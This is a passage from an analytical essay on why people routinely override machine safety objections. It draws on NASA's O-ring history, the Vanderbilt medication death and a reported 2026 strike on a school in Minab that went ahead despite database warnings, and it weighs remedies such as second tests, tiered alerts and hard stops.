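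Engineers could examine the shuttle's O-rings only after a flight. When they found damage, they worked out the cause and tried to fix it, and the shuttle kept coming back. Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains why the damage did not alarm them more. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, which suggested that the fix had worked. Unusually bad damage seemed to come from circumstances too unusual to recur, and damage that recurred often began to look normal for the shuttle.

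NASA always stopped flights to fix a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct, but its schedule and budget left no room for a thorough study of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to survive. Senior reviewers knew about the O-rings, but they relied on the project engineers' analysis, so four levels of review approved the same judgment. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, because the organization's structure hid how serious the problem was even though nobody concealed it. A headquarters that reviewed overrides by reading each unit's own explanation of them would have the same weakness.

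Following the rules also reassured people at NASA that they had done everything possible for safety. The checklist in Arkin and colleagues' two-key override carries the same risk, because someone who completes it may feel that the strike has passed a test.

After Challenger, NASA replaced managers, tracked anomalies and let engineers take part in the whole review. But its safety offices still got their money from the activities they oversaw. Foam had been coming loose for years when a piece damaged the wing of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 and the shuttle broke apart.

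### Hospitals, and some doubts about the concept

The medical ethicist John Banja (2010) applied the idea to hospitals in *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery*, using three mechanisms from research on corruption in business. Newcomers see senior people taking a shortcut and hear that this is how things work (institutionalization). Rewards and punishments then push them to join in (socialization). Everyone also has a justification, for example that the rule is stupid, slows down care, or exists for less trustworthy people (rationalization).

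Banja mostly describes rule violations, but Vaughan found "no rule violations" at NASA (quoted in Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, 2017). Her account fits a machine veto better because the system allows commanders to override a soft stop, so an inspector who looked only for broken rules would find nothing wrong with a staff that overrode every objection.

People tend to apply the concept of "normalization of deviance" after a disaster, when they know which of the many tolerated problems mattered, so these cases don't tell us how often groups tolerate a problem and come to no harm. The word "deviance" also implies that the group was wrong to change its standards. But if 85 percent of a veto's objections are mistaken, a staff that comes to expect mistaken objections has learned something true. Banja partly allows for this, suggesting that when most people ignore a rule, the hospital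 should ask whether it needs the rule.

*‘Broken hospital windows’* suggests a rival explanation. It proposes that physical and social disorder in a hospital spreads to individuals' behavior. If the same is true of command posts, a chaotic one could encourage careless overrides whatever their results. But Vaughan's explanation predicts more specifically that people will grow more confident each time they override an objection and nothing bad seems to happen.

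### How the practice spreads

The first overrides on a new system are probably careful. An officer reads the objection, checks the target again, and writes a paragraph explaining why the machine is wrong. The strike goes ahead, and no bad news follows. One good outcome can be enough to make breaking a rule seem safe, as in one of Banja's cases. A medical student watched a surgeon touch an instrument to his face mask, making the instrument unsterile, and carry on operating. The surgeon did it again five minutes later. A nurse told the student that it was no big deal, since they would load the patient with antibiotics. The patient recovered, so the student had no reason to doubt the nurse.

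After enough uneventful overrides, people tend to reduce their written reason to a stock phrase, as doctors often do. A targeting officer might type "target confirmed" every time. Such repetition is easy to find in a log, so it could be a useful early sign that overriding is becoming routine. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory notes that many hospital systems can already record each override and the user's reason.

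Newcomers then learn the shortened procedure as normal practice. In *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, an interview study in hospitals, one participant described a clinician who found the rules for obtaining blood for transfusion oddly loose when he arrived, but eventually accepted that this was how the place worked. Similarly, a new targeting officer who learns to type "target confirmed" may never find out that the box was meant for an argument justifying the override.

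Staff may also start handling objections in bulk. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes nurses who take out drugs for several patients while a medication cabinet is open. A commander could similarly sign forty overrides at the end of a briefing, or give the staff standing permission to override every objection in one district. This is sometimes sensible, such as when misaligned satellite images have set off a hundred false objections, but it means that nobody looks at the individual targets.

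Requiring a second signature may not stop overrides from becoming routine. In a neonatal unit that Banja describes, a nurse who discarded leftover medicine had to enter her password, and a second nurse had to enter hers to confirm she had seen it. The nurses were busy, disliked interrupting each other and resented the suggestion that they might steal drugs, so they shared their passwords. Two officers who trust each other could defeat a two-key override in the same way.

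In the end, someone may relax the check or turn it off, as the FAA did with the altitude warning at Guam. Banja was an expert witness in a case where an anesthesiologist switched off a patient's ventilator for an X-ray and did not turn it back on. The operating room's alarms had been set to "suspend indefinite", possibly because the staff found the beeping annoying. The patient died.

These examples come from different places, so they show that each step happens but not that one leads to the next. A group could also skip steps, for instance by disabling a check in its first week.

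### Ten overrides without bad news

A run of uneventful overrides can be misleading. In the earlier example, where the base rate is 1 percent, 90 of the veto's 585 objections are right. If a commander overrides ten objections, the chance that all ten strikes were sound is (495/585)¹⁰, or about 19 percent, so there is about an 81 percent chance that at least one was bad.

But the commander may never learn that a strike was bad. If only a fifth of bad strikes come to light, each override has about a 3 percent chance of leading to a recognized bad strike, and ten in a row will look fine 73 percent of the time. One fifth is an assumption and may be too high, since the Pentagon accepted at most a tenth of the deadly incidents that Airwars reported in Yemen.

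| Base rate of bad orders | Share of objections that are right | Chance that ten overridden strikes were all sound | Chance that all ten look sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 84% | 97% |
| 1% | 15% | 19% | 73% |
| 20% | 82% | About 1 in 25 million | 17% |

When the base rate of bad strikes is 0.1 percent, ten overrides in a row are usually harmless, so a commander who concludes that most objections are wrong is correct. At 20 percent, some of the ten strikes were almost certainly bad, but there is a one in six chance that none of the bad ones will come to light.

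The calculation treats the objections as independent. In practice, bad orders may cluster because they rely on the same outdated record, which would make long stretches without a bad order more common and the eventual discovery of bad orders worse.

A commander should learn very little from a run of overrides without bad news. Suppose a commander starts out thinking it equally likely that the veto works as described and that it is useless, objecting at random so that only 1 percent of its objections are right. After ten overrides without bad news, a commander who knows that only a fifth of bad strikes come to light should put the chance that the veto is useless at 57 percent. One who assumes that every bad strike would have come to light will put it at 83 percent. The second commander is wrongly treating a lack of complaints as proof that the strikes were sound, and verification bias distorts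 a veto's measured accuracy in the same way.

The force as a whole has much better evidence than any one commander. At 1,000 strikes a day, a force that overrode every objection would carry out about nine bad strikes a day that the veto had flagged, and about two of them would eventually be recognized as mistakes. If 20 commanders shared the objections equally, each would override about three a day, and one of those overrides would be recognized as a mistake every 11 days on average. Investigations can take months, and the commander may have changed posts by then. Unless somebody matches the recognized mistakes with the overridden objections and tells the people who overrode them, each commander will see only a long run of apparent successes.

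### The death at Vanderbilt

A medication death in Nashville shows how overrides can become routine and how their results can stay hidden. In December 2017, Charlene Murphey, 75, was recovering from a brain bleed at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. She was claustrophobic and asked for something to calm her before a scan, so a doctor ordered the sedative Versed.

Hospital nurses get many drugs from computerized cabinets, which normally let them take only what a pharmacist has approved for the patient. In an emergency, a nurse can override this limit and take a drug before a pharmacist has reviewed the order. *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), by CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, reports that an order for Versed entered the system at 2:47 p.m. on December 26 and that a pharmacist verified it two minutes later. At 2:59, nurse RaDonda Vaught used the override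 and took out vecuronium instead, which paralyzes the muscles, including those used for breathing.

Vaught had typed "VE" and found nothing, because the cabinet listed Versed under its generic name, midazolam. She then used the override, which opened a much larger list, typed "VE" again and chose the first result. A red box warned that overrides were for urgent orders. According to court documents described in NPR's *As a nurse faces prison for a deadly error, her colleagues worry*, she overlooked or bypassed at least five warnings or pop-ups. She also missed the words "Warning: Paralyzing Agent" on the bottle cap. After she gave the injection and left, Murphey stopped breathing, and died the next day.

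Vaught told the state nursing board that she had been "complacent" and distracted by a trainee. But she testified that nurses at Vanderbilt used overrides every day, even to get a bag of fluids, and that the hospital had told them to do so because a new records system was delaying the cabinets. KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that a former colleague, called by the prosecution, confirmed the delays and said nurses could use overrides to get around them. A state health investigator had also heard about computer problems with the cabinets. The hospital has neither confirmed nor denied that such overrides were widespread.

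Murphey's care supports Vaught's account. In the days before Murphey died, various nurses had used overrides to get her almost two dozen medications, according to *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* (2022) by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a patient safety nonprofit. ISMP refers to the "normalization" of these overrides and argues that Vaught probably saw no serious risk in using one.

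UF Health's *The Vanderbilt Case* (2022) recounts that the hospital's medication safety officer testified that the technical problems had ended weeks earlier. That weakens the excuse that nurses needed the override, but it would also mean they kept using it after the original reason had gone. Some of the overrides for Murphey may have been for urgent drugs, so the number of overrides alone doesn't show whether nurses were using them without need.

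Common use of the override explains only part of the error, because Vaught also missed the name on the vial and the warning on its cap. Prosecutors argued that ignoring so many warnings was reckless. The jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. She received three years' probation.

Vaught's override differs from overriding a strike veto because it skipped the cabinet's main safeguard, a pharmacist's review, before anyone could object to vecuronium. A commander who overrides a veto has already received an objection to that strike. But Vaught also continued past pop-ups, which were closer to a veto's objections.

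Even this death almost went unrecorded as an error. The hospital did not report it to state or federal regulators, although the law required it to, and the death certificate listed natural causes. Regulators learned of it from an anonymous caller in October 2018. Other hospitals had already reported similar mix-ups to ISMP, including one in which someone searched for Versed by typing "VE" and took out vecuronium. A nurse who had used the override hundreds of times without trouble might not have known about any of them.

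### Where overrides stay rare

People who regularly see a type of alert don't necessarily override it by default. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found that doctors overrode between 2 and 87 percent of alerts about drugs that are risky for older patients, depending on the study. For allergy alerts, the range was 46 to 95 percent. These ranges don't prove that some hospitals had better habits, because the alerts and patients differed between hospitals.

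A low override rate is also desirable only if most objections are right. In the same review, experts judged that no more than 57 percent of overrides of alerts for older patients were appropriate, and in one study only 14 percent were, so doctors who overrode most of these alerts were often wrong. But a force that rarely overrode the veto in the example would block hundreds of sound strikes.

Cabinet overrides are a clearer case, because a nurse who waits for the pharmacist usually gets the right drug. Hospitals can reduce these overrides by making the normal route fast enough that nurses don't need a shortcut. *Call to action*, from ECRI, another patient safety organization, recommends that pharmacists verify orders in advance whenever possible, so that nurses can take drugs from the patient's own list. Advance verification was not enough at Vanderbilt, where the pharmacist had already verified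 the order but Vaught could not find the drug under its brand name.

After Murphey's death, Vanderbilt removed vecuronium from the drugs nurses could get by override. It kept rocuronium, another paralytic, because doctors might need it in an emergency, and decided to review that choice every year. Nurses now have to type "PARA", for "paralyzing agent", to find such drugs through the override. These changes make a particular dangerous override harder while still letting staff get a paralytic in an emergency.

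Hospitals also have to decide how many overrides are too many. Said, Joosub and colleagues point out in *Analyzing override patterns in profiled automated dispensing cabinets* that no national standard exists. A hospital can still compare its units and ask why one overrides far more often than the others. The staff in that unit might be careless, or their cabinet might not stock what their patients need.

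Staff are more likely to see the risk if they hear about the harm. UF Health, a Florida hospital system, contrasts Vanderbilt's response with its own after a three-year-old boy, Sebastian Ferrero, died from about ten times the intended dose of a drug. By its own account, UF Health promptly told his parents, the medical examiner and the state, kept on the staff who were involved, and changed its procedures. The error did not involve an override, but this kind of openness tells staff about dangers they would not learn of from a long run of overrides that cause no apparent harm. ISMP worries that prosecutions like Vaught's will do the opposite by making nurses afraid to report their mistakes.

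Colleagues can also challenge a shortcut before it becomes normal. Banja cites research suggesting that telling people their behavior is unacceptable often ends it, although one hospital worker who kept tearing a fingertip off her sterile gloves stopped only after three confrontations. But in a survey of more than 1,700 health professionals, respondents found it difficult to impossible to confront colleagues about problems such as rule-breaking or incompetence. It would probably be even harder in a targeting cell, where the person who notices the shortcut may be several ranks below the person taking it.

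## Commanders and frequent objections, including the warnings before the Minab strike

Nobody has published a record of how commanders treat a machine's objections to their strikes. The closest real case is the strike on the school in Minab on February 28, 2026. According to CNN, American target databases carried warnings that the information about Iran was out of date, and senior commanders approved the strikes anyway.

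### The bypassed warnings

Citing three people familiar with the decisions, CNN first reported in July 2026 that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved strikes that included the one on the school. Cohen's CNN follow-up that month, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, repeats this. Two of the sources said the commanders acted for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

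Yuan (2026), summarizing CNN's first report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, writes that Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers for targets just before the war and for weeks after it began. Analysts didn't have time to update everything, so they started with the targets that most directly threatened American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. They left many lower-tier entries unchanged, some with information a decade old. Both of the military's target databases carried notices that the Iranian entries needed updating before use. Harici adds that the older database dates from the 1980s and has to be updated by hand.

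It is less clear how the warnings reached the commanders. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes repeated alerts inside the target-development software, while Common Dreams describes messages to senior officials. If an alert appeared beside each target as a commander approved it, the commanders overrode many separate objections. If they instead read a general notice days earlier, they made one decision to go to war with old data.

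Satellite images support part of this account. In 2013 the school and a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard shared one compound. By 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance, and an image from December 2025 showed people apparently playing in the yard. But the claims about the warnings, the pressure and the motive depend on anonymous sources. Yuan, The New Arab and Common Dreams retell CNN's reporting, so they don't corroborate it. People who worked on the target lists might prefer a story in which senior officers ignored a warning. A US official told Cohen that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. That could be true even if commanders ignored a warning at the end.

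The Pentagon's inquiry might settle these questions, but the Pentagon had not released it by late November (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). According to members of Congress, a general from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April. In May, the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In July, lawmakers were demanding the results (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). President Trump has said he doubts there can be a conclusive report.

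The death tolls differ too. O'Connor gives 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. In March, Michigan Public (2026) put the toll at 165 or more, and CNN's first report on the warnings, excerpted in Libnanews (2026), put it at nearly 200. More than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) wrote that there was still no final accounting of what happened.

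### How much a warning about old data reveals

The warnings were about the age of the information. They did not identify the building as a school, and they applied to many targets at once, so a commander could not tell from the warnings alone which targets were wrong.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a command has 1,000 targets. Of these, 400 have old records, and 12 of those are no longer military. The other 600 have recent records, and 3 of them are bad for other reasons. If we treat each warning about an old record as an objection to the target, the warnings flag 12 of the 15 bad targets, a sensitivity of 80 percent. They also flag 388 of the 985 sound targets, a false-alarm rate of 39 percent, so only 3 percent of the objections are right. Such a warning doubles the odds that a target is bad, while an objection from the veto in the earlier example multiplies them by 18.

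If the warning covered every Iranian target, as Yuan's summary suggests, it gave no help at all in choosing between them.

The commanders still had good reason to heed the warnings. Each one was correct about the record and called for a fresh look at the target, which is a much smaller step than cancelling the strike. If a fresh look takes an analyst half an hour, checking all 400 old records would take 200 hours, or one ten-hour day for 20 analysts. If they found all 12 bad targets, that would be about 17 hours of work for each one. Most people would probably accept that much work to avoid bombing a school.

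A commander who waives the warning for the whole list also takes a much larger risk than one who waives it for a single target, even if both think of the risk as 3 percent. When 3 percent of the flagged targets are bad, any one of them is probably sound. But if the errors are independent, the chance that 100 of them are all sound is only about 5 percent (0.97¹⁰⁰). Approving all 400 makes at least one mistaken strike almost certain.

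An up-to-date check would probably have saved the school, since recent images showed the separate entrance and the people in the yard. But new images help only if someone checks whether the building is still military. According to The Decoder's summary of reporting by the Los Angeles Times and The New York Times, staff reviewed the building several times without anyone updating the database, and the imagery was seven years old. If that age is right, the images were newer than the fence, and a reviewer could have noticed that the compound had changed.

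One warning was much more specific. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. The note could have justified holding this one strike without delaying hundreds of others.

### Fatigue or expediency

Alarm fatigue can explain the commanders' decision only if they had seen so many warnings about old data that they had stopped taking them seriously. The Decoder notes that American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, so officers who worked there could have become used to such records. But there is no public evidence of how these commanders had responded to earlier warnings, so nobody can tell whether they had begun to take them less seriously.

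Expediency is a simpler explanation. The commanders may have understood the warning but decided that updating the records would take too long. Two sources gave expediency as the motive, although the word could describe anything from a considered judgment about surprise to impatience. The reported pressure for targets also fits this explanation. The analysts ranked the targets and updated the most urgent ones, which they would have had little reason to do if they had stopped caring about old data, though their attitude is only indirect evidence of the commanders'.

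The military also had more potential targets to review and fewer people guarding against mistakes. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing The Washington Post, reports that the military added hundreds of locations to its potential target lists in the weeks before the war. Michigan Public reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had drastically cut back a Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians.

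On the present evidence, the commanders more likely bypassed the warnings before the Minab strike out of haste than because false alarms had made them indifferent. The warnings were correct, and the commanders bypassed them at the very start of the war, so Minab is weaker support for the theory that false alarms breed indifference. If CNN's sources are right, haste alone may lead commanders to override a correct warning.

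False alarms can still make skipping checks more tempting. In the 1,000-target example, 97 of every 100 checks on old records would find nothing wrong. An officer who checked 30 of those records would have about a 40 percent chance of finding no bad targets, and in that case could honestly tell an impatient superior that the checks had been a waste of time. If the command then skipped the checks and heard of no mistakes, skipping them could become routine, much as flying with damaged O-rings did at NASA.

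### Anomaly flags in Maven

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military also uses more open-source intelligence in targeting and has strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorizes a strike.

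These flags could be much more informative than a notice that a record is old. If the database lists a naval facility where a public map shows a school, an analyst knows exactly what to check. But additional sources will also contradict the records of some valid targets, because public maps contain mistakes and may still show a barracks under the name of the school it replaced.

Even a modest false-alarm rate would then produce many false flags. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day. If Maven wrongly flagged 5 percent of them, the staff would have had about 17 false flags on an average day and about 50 on the first day, when the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets.

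Maven also can't correct the military's authoritative databases. Unless someone updates the record, a flag that an analyst has investigated and dismissed could return whenever anyone nominates the same target, just as hospital software keeps warning about an allergy the patient doesn't have. An outdated record could be more dangerous when the flag is correct. One staff might drop a school from its target list while the database still describes it as a base, and another staff could nominate the school a month later and dismiss the flag.

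There are no public figures on how many flags Maven raises, how many are right, or what commanders do with them. The flags appear to be advisory, as the warnings before Minab probably were, so a commander in a hurry could ignore them just as easily. The stricter refresh procedures may therefore matter more, if commanders can't waive them under pressure. Some defense officials and outside experts still worry that outdated intelligence will lead to deadly errors.

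Larry Lewis, who advised the Pentagon and the State Department on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for their AI tools to include features that prevent such harm, so they don't get them. In this case they seem to have asked for them only after more than 150 people had died.

### Commanders, doctors and plant operators

Most of the evidence on overridden warnings comes from hospitals, process plants and laboratories. Commanders work under different conditions, most of which make careless overrides more likely.

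Doctors and plant operators often have to act quickly because a patient is deteriorating or a tank is filling up. Commanders sometimes face similar emergencies. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship within range of enemy aircraft, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. O'Connor notes that later investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

The building in Minab could not move or attack anyone, and the urgency reportedly came from the Pentagon. Hitting fixed targets on the first day, before the enemy can move people and equipment out, has some military value. But analysts had classed sites like this one as a lower priority, which suggests that the strike could have waited another day.

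Students in the simulated chemical plant checked fewer alarms when they had an extra task. A headquarters can create the same problem by demanding more targets, and can solve it by lowering that demand. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have extremely little time to confirm that targets are legitimate.

A senior commander can waive a warning for an entire target list, and the people best placed to object are usually subordinates. In a hospital, by contrast, many doctors decide separately whether to override a warning, so one careless doctor endangers only some of the patients.

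This makes hospital averages a poor guide to any single campaign. The doctors in Seoul overrode 54 percent of the appropriate alerts. If commanders had the same average, each of them might heed about half of the correct objections. Or half of them might heed nearly all correct objections while the rest waive every objection, in which case a town's safety would depend on who was in command. Rank can also help, because a commander who refuses to approve any target with an old record can change a whole staff's practice in a day.

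Unlike hospital software, a veto would face an enemy trying to fool it. In the earlier example, a rule against targets near schools raised 30 correct objections and 295 wrong ones, so about 9 percent were correct. If the enemy disguised another 300 military sites as schools and the veto objected to all of them, that share would fall to about 5 percent. The enemy could do this easily by adding fake entries to public maps, now that the military uses more open-source intelligence.

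Heeding the false objections protects military sites disguised as schools, but if commanders learn to override such objections, real schools lose their protection too. Deception also gives commanders an easy excuse to dismiss a correct objection, because a well-disguised barracks looks exactly like a real school.

A plant operator can usually see within minutes whether a reading has recovered, and a hospital can follow what happens to a patient, but commanders often learn much less about the people they bomb. After the Minab strike, however, Cohen reports that the first two stages of the military's battle damage assessment (the standard review of a strike's results) indicated within a week that the United States had hit the school.

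But as of early July, leaders had not ordered the third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. Sources also told Cohen that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the inquiry's interviews had revealed, although the information could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. A US official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace the third stage, because the case needed an investigator unconnected to the agencies behind the strike. That is a good reason to appoint an outsider, but not to keep useful lessons from the commanders.

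Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". The school strike drew attention from reporters and members of Congress, but a mistaken strike on a warehouse probably would not.

Nurses who bypass warnings can face criminal charges, as RaDonda Vaught did. Commanders can also be liable. The law judges them on the information reasonably available to them, so a recorded warning makes it harder for them to plead ignorance.

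After the first findings about Minab, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. When CNN reported the bypassed warnings, Rutgers law professor Adil Haque called the decision to proceed "inexcusable", according to Common Dreams. The Pentagon may disagree, but it has not published a finding on who was at fault.

The threat of liability could make commanders read objections more carefully, but it could also make them want fewer objections on file. In the 10,000-strike example, a commander who overrode all 585 objections would leave a prosecutor 585 records of ignored warnings, even though most of the warnings were wrong. A commander who feared that might ask for a higher threshold for objections or for the check to be switched off. Liability can improve decisions only if commanders expect a competent investigation,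 and they may not expect one after nine months without published findings.

### Predictions that records could test

An armed force that logged its vetoes and overrides could test several predictions about its commanders.

Commanders can be expected to override objections in bulk most often in the opening days of a campaign, when target lists are long, many records are old, and surprise is most valuable. Bulk overrides would appear in a log as dozens of approvals within a few minutes, all with the same stated reason. The prediction would be wrong if commanders considered objections one by one as often on the first day as a month later.

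Overrides should also become less selective as objections multiply, even if nobody gets tired. Suppose a staff can investigate 50 objections a day and overrides the rest unread. Of the objections it investigates, it overrides 95 percent of the wrong ones and 40 percent of the right ones, like the selective reviewer described earlier. As before, about 15 percent of all objections are right.

| Objections per day | Right objections | Right objections overridden | Override selectivity | Overall override rate |
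|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 3 (40%) | 2.4 | 87% |
| 100 | 15 | 11 (70%) | 1.4 | 93% |
| 500 | 77 | 72 (94%) | 1.06 | 99% |

In every row the staff stops four or five bad strikes a day, because that is all it can find in 50 investigations. In the last row it overrides 72 correct objections only because it lacks time. A fall in selectivity therefore does not by itself establish fatigue. Researchers would have to check whether the staff's decisions got worse over time, counting only the objections it investigated.

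The Iran campaign may already offer evidence of whether commanders ignored warnings because they were in a hurry or out of habit. By July, according to O'Connor, the head of Central Command had told Washington that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted. If haste was the reason in February, commanders should have heeded more warnings once they had fewer targets to approve, whereas a habit would have persisted. The Pentagon could check its own records for such a change, but it would have to allow for the school strike itself and the changes to Maven, which both gave commanders other reasons to be careful.

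In the chemical plant experiment, students responded to more alarms when more of the alarms were true, because they wanted to catch the faults. A command that deliberately adopts an unlawful aim has no such motive. If a fifth of its orders are bad, 82 percent of the objections from the veto in the example are right, but its commanders may override nearly all of them. Its override rate might then be the same as that of a command that faces mostly false alarms.

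To run these tests, a force would have to record each objection when it arises, how long anyone spent on it, and the reason for any override. The test for bulk overrides needs only these records, so a force could start with that one.

### Commanders who obey a wrong veto

Commanders could also make the opposite mistake and cancel sound strikes because a machine objected. In two of the experiments described earlier, one with an AI adviser and one with a gauge alarm, when the machine was wrong, participants deferred to it about a third of the time.

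Doctors in Seoul deferred much less, heeding only 4 percent of the inappropriate alerts. They were experts who could consult the patient's chart, and they had good reason to expect an alert to be wrong. Commanders who receive mostly false objections may act the same way. If so, the main problem with a veto that is usually wrong won't be that commanders defer to it too much.

Once the veto improves and its alarms are usually right, people may stop checking them, which could become a serious problem. Many of the students in Manzey and colleagues' study stopped checking such alarms.

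Suppose the designers of the veto in the 10,000-strike example cut its false-alarm rate from 5 percent to 0.9 percent, so that half of its objections are right. Wrong objections fall from 495 to 89. If commanders responded to the original veto as the doctors in Seoul did, they blocked about 20 sound strikes. If they now trust the veto enough to obey it every time, they block 89, more than four times as many, even though it raises less than a fifth as many false alarms.

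The force now stops all 90 of the bad strikes that the veto catches, up from about 42. It prevents about 48 more bad strikes but loses 69 sound ones, so it is still better off if a bad strike does more than about one and a half times as much harm as the loss of a sound one. But commanders who checked the objections could get most of the benefit and lose fewer sound strikes.

Excessive deference would also be hard to detect. If a commander obeys a wrong objection, the target stays standing, and it may never become clear that the strike would have been sound. Overriding a correct objection and hitting a school, by contrast, may leave rubble, witnesses and a recorded warning. A commander worried about blame would therefore find it safer to obey in doubtful cases, even though this would endanger soldiers waiting for air support.

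People can also defer to a machine by trusting its proposals or by assuming a strike is sound when it raises no objection. Reports disagree on how much this contributed to the Minab strike. Former military officials told Semafor that humans were to blame, not AI. But *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, lists overreliance on AI among the causes, alongside old imagery and staff cuts. These accounts may be compatible, since relying too heavily on a machine is a human error.

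If overreliance did contribute, the new anomaly flags could make some commanders less careful with targets that Maven doesn't flag. Lewis told O'Connor that, in his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged.

Some commanders in a force may override objections carelessly while others defer to them too much, and the force's overall override rate can hide both problems. Suppose 85 percent of objections go to commanders who override every one, and the other 15 percent go to commanders who obey every one. The override rate is then 85 percent, the same as a perfect reviewer's, but the force stops only about 14 of the 100 bad strikes and blocks about 74 sound ones.

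## Ways to cut false alarms and keep overrides selective

To get commanders to heed correct objections, a force can remove wrong ones before anybody sees them or help people tell the two apart. Hospitals and air forces have tried both, but nobody appears to have tried either on a strike veto. Many of the medical studies are weak. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that only 2 of 13 randomized trials kept staff from knowing in advance which group the next participant would join. A measure that works in a clinic may also be too slow for 1,000 strikes a day.

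### A second test

In the 10,000-strike example, the veto raises 585 objections, of which 90 are right. A second test with the same error rates could then check those 585 orders, and a human would see only the objections it confirms. If the two tests' errors are independent, the second test confirms 81 of the 90 right objections and about 25 of the 495 wrong ones. That leaves about 106 objections, of which 77 percent are right.

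The force could get a similar share of right objections from the first test alone by raising its threshold, but it would then catch only about half of the bad orders. With the second test it still catches 81 of 100, because that test adds evidence, although it also dismisses nine correct objections from the first. If only 0.1 percent of orders are bad, two tests are not enough, since about 8 right objections and 25 wrong ones would remain.

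These figures depend heavily on the tests being independent. Suppose the second test always gives the same result as the first for some share of orders, perhaps because both use the same database, and the two tests are independent for the rest.

| Share of orders on which the second test repeats the first | Right objections left | Wrong objections left | Share of objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
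| None | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| 10% | 82 | 72 | 53% |
| 20% | 83 | 119 | 41% |
| 50% | 86 | 260 | 25% |
| All | 90 | 495 | 15% |

If the second test merely repeats the first test's result on more than about one order in eight, most of the remaining objections are wrong again. Developers can check for this by running both tests on sound orders. Independent tests would both raise a false alarm on about 25 of every 10,000 sound orders, so a much higher number would show that the tests share a weakness.

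The tests can also miss the same bad orders. Two tests that relied on the outdated record of the Minab site would both have allowed the strike. It would be better for one test to compare the target with lists of schools and hospitals, and for another to check recent images for signs of civilian use.

A force that worries more about misses can instead have the machine object when either test flags an order. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar approach in breast screening. AI examined mammograms in addition to the usual two readers, and the cases it flagged went to further human review. With the two invented strike tests, the either-test rule would catch 99 of the 100 bad orders but also raise about 965 false alarms, so only 9 percent of the objections would be right.

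Requiring both tests to agree should still work at a high tempo if the evidence for the second test already exists. At 1,000 strikes a day, the staff would get about 11 objections a day instead of 58 or 59, and at ten minutes each could review them in under two hours. If the second test has to wait for a drone or satellite to take new pictures, this approach suits buildings much better than vehicles.

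### Alerts in tiers

The force could keep the 479 objections that the second test doesn't confirm, but show them only as advisory flags and reserve soft stops for the other 106. Many hospitals sort their drug alerts similarly, though usually by how dangerous the drug combination is.

In *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009) reviewed past alert records from two hospitals, only one of which sorted its alerts into tiers by severity. Clinicians at that hospital accepted 100 percent of the most severe alerts, compared with 34 percent at the other, according to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*.

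The difference is very large, but tiers may not explain all of it. The study was not randomized, and the two hospitals' doctors and patients may have differed. A hard stop would also produce a 100 percent acceptance rate, so the rate may reflect orders that doctors could not place more than warnings that persuaded them. The rate also doesn't show whether accepting every severe alert was right for the patients.

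A sensible top tier would include objections that are either likely to be right or very serious if they are. An objection might have only a 3 percent chance of being right but concern a hospital with 200 patients. If the force sorts objections by probability alone, this one ends up among the advisory flags, where a busy staff may never read it.

Tiers work well at a high tempo because they reduce interruptions. But they also let an impatient command quietly weaken the veto. A commander who would hesitate to switch off the rule against targets near schools may be willing to move it to a lower tier. Maven's anomaly flags appear to be advisory, so in effect they are all in the lower tier already.

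### A hard stop at two hospitals

In the best trial of a hard stop, the stop changed what doctors prescribed, but the ethics board halted the trial because the stop also delayed treatment. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*, describe the trial, which their team began at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals in August 2006. It tested ways to keep clinicians from prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with an antibiotic that makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed. Normally, a pharmacist phoned any clinician who ordered both. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians either to this practice or to a computer alert that blocked the order.

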